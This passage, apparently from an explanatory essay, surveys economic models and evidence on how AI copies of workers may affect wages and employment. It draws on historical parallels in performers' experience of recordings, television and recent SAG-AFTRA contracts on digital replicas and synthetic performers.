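| More compute than tasks, but every task needs a person | 0 | 0 | All income goes to people, and their pay becomes more equal |

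Garicano calls compute scarce in the top row, while Ide and Talamàs call it abundant in the same economy, where there are more copies than people can work with but too few to attempt every task. The price of a task is what a firm would pay for the chance to do it. A firm owns tasks if it already has that chance, as a law firm does when its clients regularly send it contracts.

Firms can also create tasks. Somebody has to turn a vague need into a job that a copy can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Garicano assumes that this costs the same for every new task. Competition then ensures that

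price of a task + rental rate of compute = 0.6

If preparing a task costs 0.2, entrepreneurs keep preparing tasks as long as the price of a task is higher than that, so the price settles at 0.2 and compute earns the remaining 0.4. A person who is exactly as good as a copy also earns 0.4. If preparation costs 0.7, a new task loses money even when compute is free, so nobody prepares any. Compute then earns nothing, and the owners of existing tasks get the whole 0.6.

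Garicano concludes that people become redundant only if copies can work alone, compute exceeds the available tasks, and new tasks cost too much to prepare. But people who keep their jobs may earn very little. If preparation costs 0.59, firms still create tasks, but a person who is as good as a copy earns 0.01. The assumption that the preparation cost is constant is also doubtful. If firms prepare the easiest tasks first, the cost will rise as compute grows, although copies that help with the preparation could bring it down again.

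A rental rate of zero could not last, because copies use power and nobody would replace chips that earn nothing. If running a copy costs 0.05, task owners get 0.55, and people who know less than a copy can keep working only if they accept 0.05 or less.

Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs a person. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 the AI system CheXNet beat radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs when Garicano wrote in September 2025. Real cases vary more than benchmarks do, and hospitals need someone who is liable for mistakes. Much of the job's value also comes from managing the patient rather than classifying the image.

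The example only partly fits the theory. If capable AI is nearly free and any person can fill the human role, less knowledgeable people should be able to read scans with its help, which would narrow the gap between their pay and a radiologist's. Radiologists' pay has presumably held up because hospitals need a qualified radiologist. If so, the qualification is the scarce input, and regulators could make it less scarce by letting nurses or copies sign the reports.

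*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that people are the scarce input. In its account, the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, because unchecked AI work can look useful while doing damage. Checking already makes up $11.25 of the $14.55 cost of a copy-hour of contract review. In Ide and Talamàs's framework, a second copy of the same model can't do the checking, because it fails on the same tasks as the first. A better model might be able to, so human checkers are safe from replacement only while they know things that the best copies don't.

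### Work that only people can do

If buyers want certain services only from people, human labour stays scarce no matter how good the copies become. In Hanson's growth model, if human-only work keeps a 5 per cent share of output, wages fall at first and then rise with the economy. If output starts at $80,000 per person, the average wage falls from $20,000 to $4,000, then reaches about $56,000 after nine years.

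This depends on buyers spending the same 5 per cent of a much larger income on human services. If they want only one haircut a month from a person, getting richer does not create more work for barbers, and everyone who needs a job competes for the few that remain.

In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) argues that some work will stay human whatever buyers prefer, because AI cannot learn it. Models learn from records, mostly text, while some skills come from experience that leaves no record, such as a teacher's sense that a student has shut down. Wong assumes that certain tasks are impossible without such skills, so copies cannot do them even if compute is free. As copies make other things cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on these tasks, and wages for the skills rise.

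One of Wong's examples is IKEA, which introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was soon resolving about 47 per cent of customer inquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. Wong also compares 746 US occupations and finds that standard measures of exposure to AI mostly reflect how intellectually complex a job is. They reflect little of how much the job depends on dealing with people, so nurses and paralegals get similar scores.

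This is good evidence that the measures leave something out, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn what's missing. A system that teaches students directly could learn from how they respond, even if no teacher wrote down what she noticed. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any skill that AI lacks, so he and Wong disagree about whether the cost of replacing a person is finite.

The compute needed to replace a worker could be finite but so large that the possibility of replacement makes no difference for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that perception and movement, which people find easy, often take enormous amounts of compute. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work took 10,000 units of compute at $3 each, the ceiling on her wage would be $30,000 an hour. People could then keep essential physical work for decades, or forever if compute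 stopped growing.

### What buyers pay for human work

Much of the research that finds a preference for human work measures opinions rather than spending. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises studies in which people rated the same paintings lower when told that a machine had made them, with similar results for music. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person.

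In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared how well people and an AI model could instruct an AI coding agent to improve simple computer games. The model wrote its instructions in a single message and couldn't test the result. Buyers could then pay real money to play an improved version instead of the plain one. In the first study, they were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. In a later study, buyers were also willing to pay less for games by professionals, such as game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's.

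Buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when labels told them, a difference that could easily be chance. They later remembered 93 per cent of the labels correctly, so they had noticed them. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human's games either.

Playing a cheap game for a minute is a weak test of whether people want a human nurse or a live musician. AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment measures demand for human ideas rather than for human labour in general. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether the result extends to stars in music or books, and they think buyers who know the maker might care more than buyers who only see a label.

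There is little evidence from actual markets. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, as an early sign of a separate market for human art. The paper acknowledges that Cara is not yet evidence of a lasting price premium.

Even a lasting premium for human work might be too small to keep someone in her job. A client who can buy contract review for $5 per copy-hour will pay a person $60 an hour only if he values having a person do it at an extra $55 an hour. If he would pay 10 per cent extra, she can charge at most $5.50 an hour.

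## How wages move during the transition

In Restrepo's model, if replacing an hour of a nurse's bedside care takes 10 units of compute, she ends up earning $30 an hour once a unit of compute is worth $3. How her wage reaches that level depends on whether the economy is short of compute or short of the know-how to use it.

### Two routes to the same wage

Suppose the nurse's job has three tasks. It takes 2 units of compute to replace an hour of scheduling, 5 for an hour of checking medicines, and 10 for an hour of bedside care.

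If engineers already know how to automate all three tasks but compute is scarce, hospitals wait for it to get cheaper. When compute costs $20 a unit, replacing an hour of scheduling costs $40, so no hospital does it while nurses earn $30. At $15 a unit, copies and nurses cost the same for scheduling. As compute gets cheaper still, nurses' pay falls with it, and they gradually move to the other two tasks. Their pay stops falling when the last nurse leaves scheduling. By then cheap compute is expanding the rest of the economy, which makes the nurses' remaining work more valuable, and their pay rises until copies become worth using for medicines too.

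If compute is plentiful and know-how is scarce, copies take over a task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. The table gives hypothetical wages for both routes. Compute costs $3 throughout the right-hand column.

| Task that copies take over | Nurse's wage when compute is short | Nurse's wage when know-how is short |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | $30 | $50 |
| Scheduling | Slides from $30 to $28 as compute falls from $15 to $14, then recovers | Drops to $45 overnight |
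| Medicines | Slides from $35 to $32 as compute falls from $7 to $6.40, then recovers | Jumps to $80 overnight |
| Bedside care | Slides from $45 to $30 as compute falls from $4.50 to $3 | Drops to $30 overnight |

When know-how is scarce, nurses' pay can rise or fall the first two times one of their tasks is automated. Displaced nurses crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers pay, while higher productivity raises it. When the last task, bedside care, is automated, pay must fall. Nurses had earned $80 because only they could do this work and the rest of the hospital could not expand without it. Replacing their work now costs $30, and they have no other task to move to.

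Restrepo proves these patterns for an economy where all work is a bottleneck and where more compute in one area makes people more valuable in others. When compute is scarce, pay never jumps and total wages rise throughout, even while some workers' pay falls. When know-how is scarce, total wages can jump up or down. He notes that the actual path could combine features of both cases.

A high and rising wage is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe. On the second route, the nurse's pay peaks just before it collapses, so a student who chose nursing because it paid $80 could graduate into a job that pays $30.

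### When people stop being scarce

Restrepo's nurse loses her premium when copies can do her last task. Workers can lose theirs sooner if they can move freely between all tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy where output needs every task, and more of one task is a poor substitute for less of another. People can do all of the tasks, and in some of them one machine can do the work of one person.

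The table applies the model's formulas to a hypothetical economy with 100 equally important tasks, 100 people and 1,000 machines. These proportions match one of Korinek and Suh's examples.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines on each of those tasks | People on each remaining task | Output per person | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82 | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
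| 88 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91 | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that limit output, and the wage rises almost sevenfold. After about 82 tasks have been automated, the crowding of people into the remaining tasks matters more, and the wage falls by 85 per cent over the next nine tasks, although output is still growing. By the end, nine tasks still need people, but every task has eleven workers, human or machine, so an extra person adds no more output than an extra machine and earns no more.

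If K is the number of machines and L the number of people, people stop being scarce when

share of tasks machines can do = (K ÷ L) ÷ (1 + K ÷ L)

The threshold is ten-elevenths of all tasks with ten machines per person, and about 99 per cent with a hundred. Investment in machines can therefore postpone the fall in wages. Wages depend on whether the number of machines grows faster than engineers find new uses for them.

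Korinek and Suh calculate how the speed of automation affects wages, assuming that some tasks can never be automated. With their parameters, wages grow by 2 per cent a year if the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Wages grow fastest, at 18 per cent a year, if that share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. If it shrinks by 15 per cent, wages grow by only 6 per cent, and if it shrinks by more than 18 per cent, wages collapse because investment cannot keep up. These parameters describe an economy that would grow by 18 per cent a year once fully automated, so the pattern is more believable than the exact figures.

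If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes twenty years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated. In one where it takes five years, they collapse after about three. If a sudden burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people, wages start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has made people scarce again. A fixed supply of a resource such as minerals rules out that recovery. If minerals receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow.

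This collapse is compatible with Restrepo's proof that total wages end up no lower than before AI, because he compares them with wages in an economy without compute. The wage in the table's last row is also 1.0, the same as when machines could do nothing.

### Where the fall stops

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the wage falls 64 per cent, from about 1.40 to 0.50. Trammell objects that this final level depends on which parameter is held fixed as machines become perfect substitutes. Korinek and Suh fix capital's weight in the production function. Trammell argues that it would be equally reasonable to fix the difference between that weight and the substitution parameter, which would give a different wage.

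Korinek and Suh similarly assume, in effect, that robots are cheap. In their simulations, one unit of capital can replace a person, although each worker starts with 4.6 units. In Trammell's model economy of robots and equipment, where each worker starts with four units, wages halve if a robot takes 1 unit of capital and double if it takes 64. If robots were expensive, people would still lose their scarcity premium at the threshold, but they might end up earning more than they do now.

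### If AI does the thinking and people do the rest

Korinek and Suh treat physical and mental tasks alike in their main model. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) separates them because AI improves much faster than robots. Intelligence work is anything a person could do remotely. Physical work requires someone to be there in person, so it includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as cooking. The economy needs both kinds, and AI can take over only intelligence work.

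As AI does more of the intelligence work, people move into physical jobs. With Kording and Marinescu's main parameters,

wage = constant × (output ÷ share of workers in physical jobs)^1.67

If automation raises output by 10 per cent and the share of workers in physical jobs rises from 30 to 31.5 per cent, wages rise by about 8 per cent. If the share instead rises to 36 per cent, wages fall by about 14 per cent because too many workers have to share the same kitchens and classrooms.

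If the amount of AI capital stays fixed, wages rise at first and then fall. If AI capital doubles every six months while AI takes over all intelligence work within five years, wages rise and then level off. Even if AI capital doubles only every two years, wages never fall unless virtual products can easily replace physical ones, for example if patients accept an app instead of a clinic visit. In that case, wages fall and then recover slowly after AI has taken over all the intelligence work.

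Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the model's weights to illustrate the rise and fall in wages, so that pattern is a weak forecast. When they raise the weight on physical work from 0.20 to 0.35, wages only rise. The formula is more useful because statisticians can measure both quantities in it. Wages can fall only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises, and Kording and Marinescu cite a study suggesting that this had not begun. In that study, firms that used AI were growing faster than others, so the share of workers in physical occupations such as food preparation was falling.

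Fast growth in computing looks good for workers in Kording and Marinescu's model, while fast automation looks dangerous in Korinek and Suh's. In both models, more capital helps workers, and spreading the same capital over more tasks can hurt them. The models differ on what happens when AI can do all intelligence work. Kording and Marinescu expect wages to hold up because people still have physical jobs, but Korinek and Suh's worst scenarios include machines that can do those jobs too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon robots will be able to do physical work well enough to replace people.

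### Whether pay or employment falls first

In the models so far, everyone keeps working and only pay adjusts. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* also lets the number of paid hours change. Jobs disappear before new ones replace them, because a software company can use AI to answer customers' questions with fewer staff almost immediately, but it takes longer to win enough new customers to need those staff again, or to turn a cheap prototype into a business that hires people.

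In the model, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient in its use of compute, and starting a new product takes a quarter less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, paid hours drop by 4.6 per cent and real wages by 9.2 per cent. Hours recover after about three years. If the gain spreads over seven years, which is closer to how firms have adopted AI, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent and wages dip by 0.1 per cent.

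The spread of computing in the United States followed roughly this order. By 1982, established firms had lost jobs in industries that were more exposed to automation patents. For each standard deviation of exposure, the loss equalled about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment, and new firms had made up less than one percentage point of that. The estimates for 1998 suggest that new firms later made up much of the remaining loss, but these estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

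Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) expect the opposite order in *The Economics of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind essay. They treat the economy as a contest between organisations, in which AI's effect depends on both how well it performs individual tasks and how well its copies work together. In a note on the essay, Imas wrote that the impact will probably show up in wages before it does in employment or market structure.

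新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay and its working paper, describes a test of 100 people in six fields, including mathematics and economics. A person's score in one field hardly predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. Firms exist partly to put such people together, and copies are not yet good at this. In the model, a firm of only copies works best with about seven of them. The model also has specialists' pay falling by 30 per cent when AI matches the average person, although nobody loses a job. Once AI beats every specialist, the best-paid people are coordinators, who score worst on the individual tests.

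The two accounts agree about pay more than their headline findings suggest, since the sudden shock in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cuts wages by twice as much as hours. In practice, though, employers are reluctant to cut the pay of existing staff. If a specialist's work becomes worth 30 per cent less, her employer may keep paying her the same and leave the next vacancy unfilled, so the first person to lose income would be someone the firm would otherwise have hired.

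### What payrolls have recorded since 2022

US payroll records seem to follow that pattern. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which handles payrolls for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

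Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the sample as a whole grew by about 6 per cent.

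The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs left or lost their jobs more often than before. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employers adjusted employment rather than base pay.

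That last finding counts against the order in the DeepMind essay, but not decisively. Base pay leaves out bonuses, and payroll records include only people who got a job. If firms hire fewer graduates and pick the strongest, average starting pay may not fall even though the typical graduate's prospects get worse. AI may also not yet have reached the level at which the essay predicts specialists' pay will fall.

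The most serious doubt about the study concerns education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons. Without adjustments, young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, and the margin of error includes zero.

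Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect if AI is good at what people learn in college. They find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. High interest rates now look like a weak explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Other critics note that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree, but add that exposed occupations had returned to about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. They acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

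Other evidence is mixed. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, which rules out effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or hours two years after workers adopted AI. It also cites Revelio Labs, which repeated the American comparison using workers' online profiles. By August 2026, Revelio found a gap of 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for workers of all ages in the most exposed occupations. If the 7 per cent figure holds up, it would mean that the effect has begun to reach experienced workers.

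In official American data up to March 2026, the more exposed industries had not lost noticeably more jobs at existing workplaces than other industries. This doesn't contradict the payroll study. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed occupations. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed workers comes to about 1 per cent of all jobs, which is too small for the industry comparison to detect. According to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a slow transition and no effect would look the same in these totals.

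The payroll study fits an early stage of Restrepo's path, in which copies take over a worker's simpler tasks and people who can do the harder ones keep their jobs. Graduates who have learned only the simpler tasks can't yet do the work that remains. If firms hire few graduates for long enough, experienced workers will become scarcer, which may raise their pay for a while even as AI improves.

### Britain from 1780 to 1840

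Wages can lag behind output per worker for longer than a working life. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by another 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, so by 1900 wages had made up most of the lost ground.

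Allen's explanation resembles Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment. On this account, new machinery raised the demand for capital, and the rate of profit roughly doubled. Workers' wages were too low for them to save much, so the money for more machines and factories came mainly from profits and took decades to accumulate. Wages began to keep up with output once this investment had provided enough capital for the whole workforce.

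Historians dispute how large the gap was and what caused it. Real wages depend on the prices of bread, rent and clothing, and Gregory Clark's price index implies a much larger rise in wages than Allen's. Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth for the stagnation of the late eighteenth century. The wars with France, which lasted with short breaks from 1793 to 1815, made food expensive.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), Nicholas Crafts found that labour's share of national income changed little, and he rejected the idea that capital had gained at labour's expense. Wages kept up with output when he adjusted them for the prices of what workers produced, and fell behind only when he adjusted them for the prices of what workers bought. For a 46 per cent wage rise on the first measure to be a 12 per cent rise on the second, the goods workers bought would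 have to become about 30 per cent more expensive relative to the goods they produced.

If Allen is right, the length of the gap depends on how quickly investment catches up, and investors today can build data centres much faster than Victorian manufacturers could build mills. But faster investment in machines might not have helped workers much if Crafts is right, because food and housing had become expensive. Copies could cause the same problem by making contract reviews and software cheap while a contract reviewer still spends most of her pay on rent and groceries.

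## What happened to performers when their work could be copied

A recording or broadcast lets one trained performer serve many audiences, and each extra listener costs almost nothing. This has come closer to copying a worker than any other way of making labour abundant. Musicians and actors have dealt with it for about a century, and some of those who lost work recovered part of the money.

### Why being slightly better pays so much

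The economist Sherwin Rosen's 1981 article "The Economics of Superstars" tries to explain why the best performers earn far more than the next best, even though "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between them (quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*).

Rosen's explanation depends on two conditions. First, serving another customer must be cheap, as when a television performer "literally clones his performance to whoever happens to tune in" (quoted on the teaching site Living Economics). Second, customers must be unwilling to accept quantity in place of quality. Two mediocre comedians are a poor substitute for one good one. If everyone can watch the best comedian for the price of watching the tenth best, the tenth best loses most of her audience.

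Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of the model in which each theatre hires one entertainer and the best entertainers work in the largest theatres. If p is the share of entertainers who are at least as good as a given person, she earns

pay = b × (1 ÷ p)^(d ÷ c)

The number d is larger when theatres and talents are more unequal, and c is larger when big audiences are expensive to serve. The number b changes with the price of entertainment, which falls when stars reach more of the public.

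Suppose that d is 0.3, that television halves c from 1 to 0.5, and that b falls from $100 to $60 a week.

| Entertainer's rank | Weekly pay before television | Weekly pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | $794 | $3,786 |
| Top 1 in 100 | $398 | $951 |
| Top 1 in 10 | $200 | $239 |
| Middle | $123 | $91 |

If talent accounts for only 0.01 of d and theatre size for the rest, the entertainer in the top row is about 2 per cent better than the one below her. She earns twice as much as that entertainer before television and four times as much afterwards. The middling entertainer's pay falls by about a quarter, and some of those below her leave for other work.

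Economists still argue about parts of this. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, doubts that stars have to be more talented than other performers. He argues that people enjoy a performer more when their friends also know her work, so luck can make one of several equally talented performers a star. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, argues that small differences in quality need not produce large differences in earnings. The dispute with Adler matters less for middling performers, because they lose their audience to the star whether the star won it by talent or by luck.

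### What television did to local entertainers

Early American television stations mostly had to film live and near their own antennas. A new station therefore gave one city's entertainers a much larger audience, while entertainers elsewhere still played to a few hundred people at a time. The government chose which places got stations first based on fixed characteristics such as population, so a local boom in show business did not bring a station sooner.

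Koenig used this to compare 722 local labour markets in the censuses from 1940 to 1970. He measured how much more pay changed for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in places with stations than in places without them.

Two accidents of history helped rule out other causes. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Entertainers' top incomes did not change in places where the freeze blocked stations that were next in line. Then the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centres. By 1970 the places that had once filmed their own shows no longer had an unusually large number of highly paid entertainers.

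While local filming lasted, each station raised the share of entertainers in the top 1 per cent of American earners by 4 percentage points, from a base of about 4 per cent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The number between the 25th and 90th percentiles fell, and the number in badly paid work rose. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent wherever people could receive a signal, though the margin of error puts the fall anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent.

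Rosen's model predicts these results, and the blocked stations make it hard to think of another explanation. But the census does not follow individuals, so nobody knows what entertainers earned after they left the trade.

Most of the performers who gained from television had already been doing well. Koenig traced people listed as television stars in 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that roughly 60 per cent had then been in the top tenth of earners. Their success did not always last. Korla Pandit, an organist with his own show on a Los Angeles station, reached a much larger audience through television and became a local favourite, but he lost that audience once other people's shows could be brought to Los Angeles on tape. He failed to become a national star, and by the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

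### The musicians' strike against records

Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films. After *The Jazz Singer* made recorded sound popular in 1927, a recording by one studio orchestra could accompany every screening of a film in the country. Cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians within a few years, and the studios could hire only a small fraction of them. For example, if 1,000 cinemas each employed ten musicians, a studio orchestra of fifty could replace all 10,000.

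Records threatened much of the work that was left. The American Federation of Musicians complained that records played on the radio and in jukeboxes were replacing live players, according to *Sound Work* (2013). On 1 August 1942 the union, led by James Petrillo, stopped its members, about 136,000 musicians, from recording.

In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if manufacturers paid it a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls this approach novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The manufacturers refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control. They also still had some new music to sell, because the union did not count singers as musicians, and Frank Sinatra and others kept recording with small vocal groups in place of a band.

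Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and smaller companies followed within months. They agreed to pay between a quarter of a cent and two cents a record, according to WorldHistory.us. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. RCA made its first new recording the day after the signing, Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported. More than 600 labels eventually signed, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022).

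The union used the royalties to pay musicians to give free public concerts. In 1947 Congress banned most employer payments to unions, which made the fund illegal in its original form. The musicians struck again in January 1948, for eleven months, until the record companies agreed to an independent fund that both sides would oversee, which became the Music Performance Trust Fund.

Musicians could receive this money without having played on any record. A label paid its studio players for the session, and each copy it sold then added a little to the pay of musicians who might have lost jobs in dance halls. If a record cost 50 cents and carried a 1-cent royalty, the royalty could hardly have slowed sales, and 100 million records a year would have brought in $1 million. At $10 per musician per concert, that would have paid for 100,000 engagements, or less than one a year for each union member,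 which was useful but not enough to live on.

A similar royalty on contract review would barely raise the reviewer's wage. If an hour of a copy's work costs $5, a 2 per cent royalty raises the ceiling on her wage from $5 to $5.10. But the fund grows as copies do more work. If copies eventually do 100 hours of review for every hour that people used to do, the royalty collects $10 for each hour that people used to do.

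### Replicas and synthetic performers

Actors now bargain over two kinds of copy. A digital replica is a computer-generated version of an identifiable performer. A synthetic performer looks like a real person but does not depict any particular person.

In 2025 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, agreed terms with American advertisers for both digital replicas of actors and synthetic performers. According to Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*, an advertiser that uses a replica needs the actor's consent. It pays her one and a half times the usual fee for a day's session, plus the fees she would have earned when the commercial aired if she had performed in person. For a synthetic performer that appears alongside a human one, the advertiser pays one and a half session fees into the union's health and pension plans, plus the benefit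 contributions that a human performer's fees would have required. These payments, like those from the musicians' fund, go to the profession as a group.

SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) tells members that the deal "removed economic advantages for the use of synthetic performers". That looks too optimistic for leading roles. An on-camera actor earns $10,000 for a year of streaming. If her session fee is $1,000 and counts towards that sum, she costs the advertiser $12,350 with benefit contributions of 23.5 per cent, and her replica costs about $12,970. A synthetic performer costs about $4,200 plus the expense of generating it, because the advertiser owes the contributions on $10,000 but not the $10,000 itself. The Joint Policy Committee's *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), which explains the rules to advertisers,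 states this explicitly.

The union's claim holds better for extras, who get no fees when an ad airs. A synthetic extra costs 50% more than a human one at minimum rates. But in a crowd scene, the advertiser owes nothing for synthetic extras once it has paid 45 people.

For film and television, the union was expected to ask for more in 2026. Under a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a compensation fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, studio sources called the proposal a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

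A payment that large would discourage copying, whereas the musicians' royalty of about a cent on a record let copying go ahead and took a small share of the proceeds. In contract review, the payment would add $60 to the $5 cost of a copy-hour, and few firms would then use copies. If it succeeded in protecting jobs, the fund would stay nearly empty.

The studios agreed instead not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a producer must show this value over both a live actor and a digital replica. The producer must also notify the union and bargain. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can seek damages through arbitration, and these may exceed what an actor would have earned. The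 contract does not define "significant additional value", so the strength of this protection depends on arbitrators, who have not yet ruled on the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects studios to be deterred by this uncertainty and by a process that he thinks would take about a month.

Members ratified the contract in June with 91 per cent in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). It runs until June 2030 and sets a minimum payment for replicas that the producer did not create, such as one an actor has made of herself. It also gives her residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a live performance would have earned them. For productions that begin filming from July 2027, studios will need her consent to dub her into another language with a replica. They also may not use her replica during a strike if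 its use requires her consent and she could have refused to work, which closes a gap like the one that singers left in 1942. Television animation contracts that members ratified in October add AI protections over the same four years (Ray, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, 2026).

### Why a trained model is harder to bargain over

The strike had force because a record can play only the song that is on it, so labels needed musicians to come back to the studio to record new hits. A trained model can review contracts that no lawyer has seen before, so its copies would still be able to do this work even if every reviewer whose work went into its training stopped.

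This also changes who gets the star's income. A television station had to keep paying its best comedian because only she could produce her next show. A model that has learned from the best contract reviewer can work without her, so its owner gets the profit for as long as competition leaves any.

Some people may still become stars by using copies. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable person supervises about thirteen copies and earns more than before, because they extend her reach much as television extended a comedian's. Rosen's second condition limits this effect, though. Two ordinary reviewers can usually clear as many routine contracts as one excellent reviewer, and Koenig expects superstar effects to be weak or absent where talent is so easily replaced.

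Performers were also in a better position to demand payment than a contract reviewer is. A musician could decline to record, and an actor can now decline to have a replica made. A contract reviewer's employer normally owns the reviews she writes, and she has no claim on a model that somebody trains on them. Performers' rights were limited, however. The musicians won their royalty by refusing to work, and 65 years after the ban began, Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today* (2007) still referred to a "looming performance-royalty battle."

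Even actors have secured little control over AI training. The 2025 commercials contract requires the union's consent before anyone trains AI on performers' data. But when a studio sells an outside company the right to train a public AI system on union members' performances, the 2026 film and television contract only requires the studio to notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including "remuneration, if any".

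Compensation would also be harder to calculate for a displaced contract reviewer than for an actor. A synthetic performer fills a role that one actor would have played at a union-negotiated rate, so the payment can be set at one and a half times the session fee. When copies take over contract review, the person who loses out may be someone the firm never hired, and there is no session fee on which to base a payment.

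## Who collects the income from copied work

When a client pays a dollar for a contract review done by a copied worker, the money passes through a chain of companies. An application firm sells the review and rents the trained model from a developer. The developer rents chips from a cloud company, which pays for the chips, power, land and buildings. The chip maker buys memory. Each company can earn more than its costs only as long as something stops others from doing the same work for less.

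The table shows one way the dollar might divide. The developer spends 60 per cent of its revenue running the model, in line with Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025. The profit margins of the last three companies match those that Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and the memory maker SK hynix reported in autumn 2026. The other numbers are invented.

| Company | Receives | Pays to suppliers | Operating profit |
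|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $1.00 | 80¢ to the developer | Part of the remaining 20¢ |
| Model developer | 80¢ | 48¢ to the cloud company | What is left of 32¢ after training and staff |
| Cloud company | 48¢ | 20¢ for chips, 9¢ for power, buildings and staff | 19¢ |
| Chip maker | 20¢ | 2¢ for memory, 3¢ for other manufacturing | 13¢ |
| Memory maker | 2¢ | 0.4¢ for all its costs | 1.6¢ |

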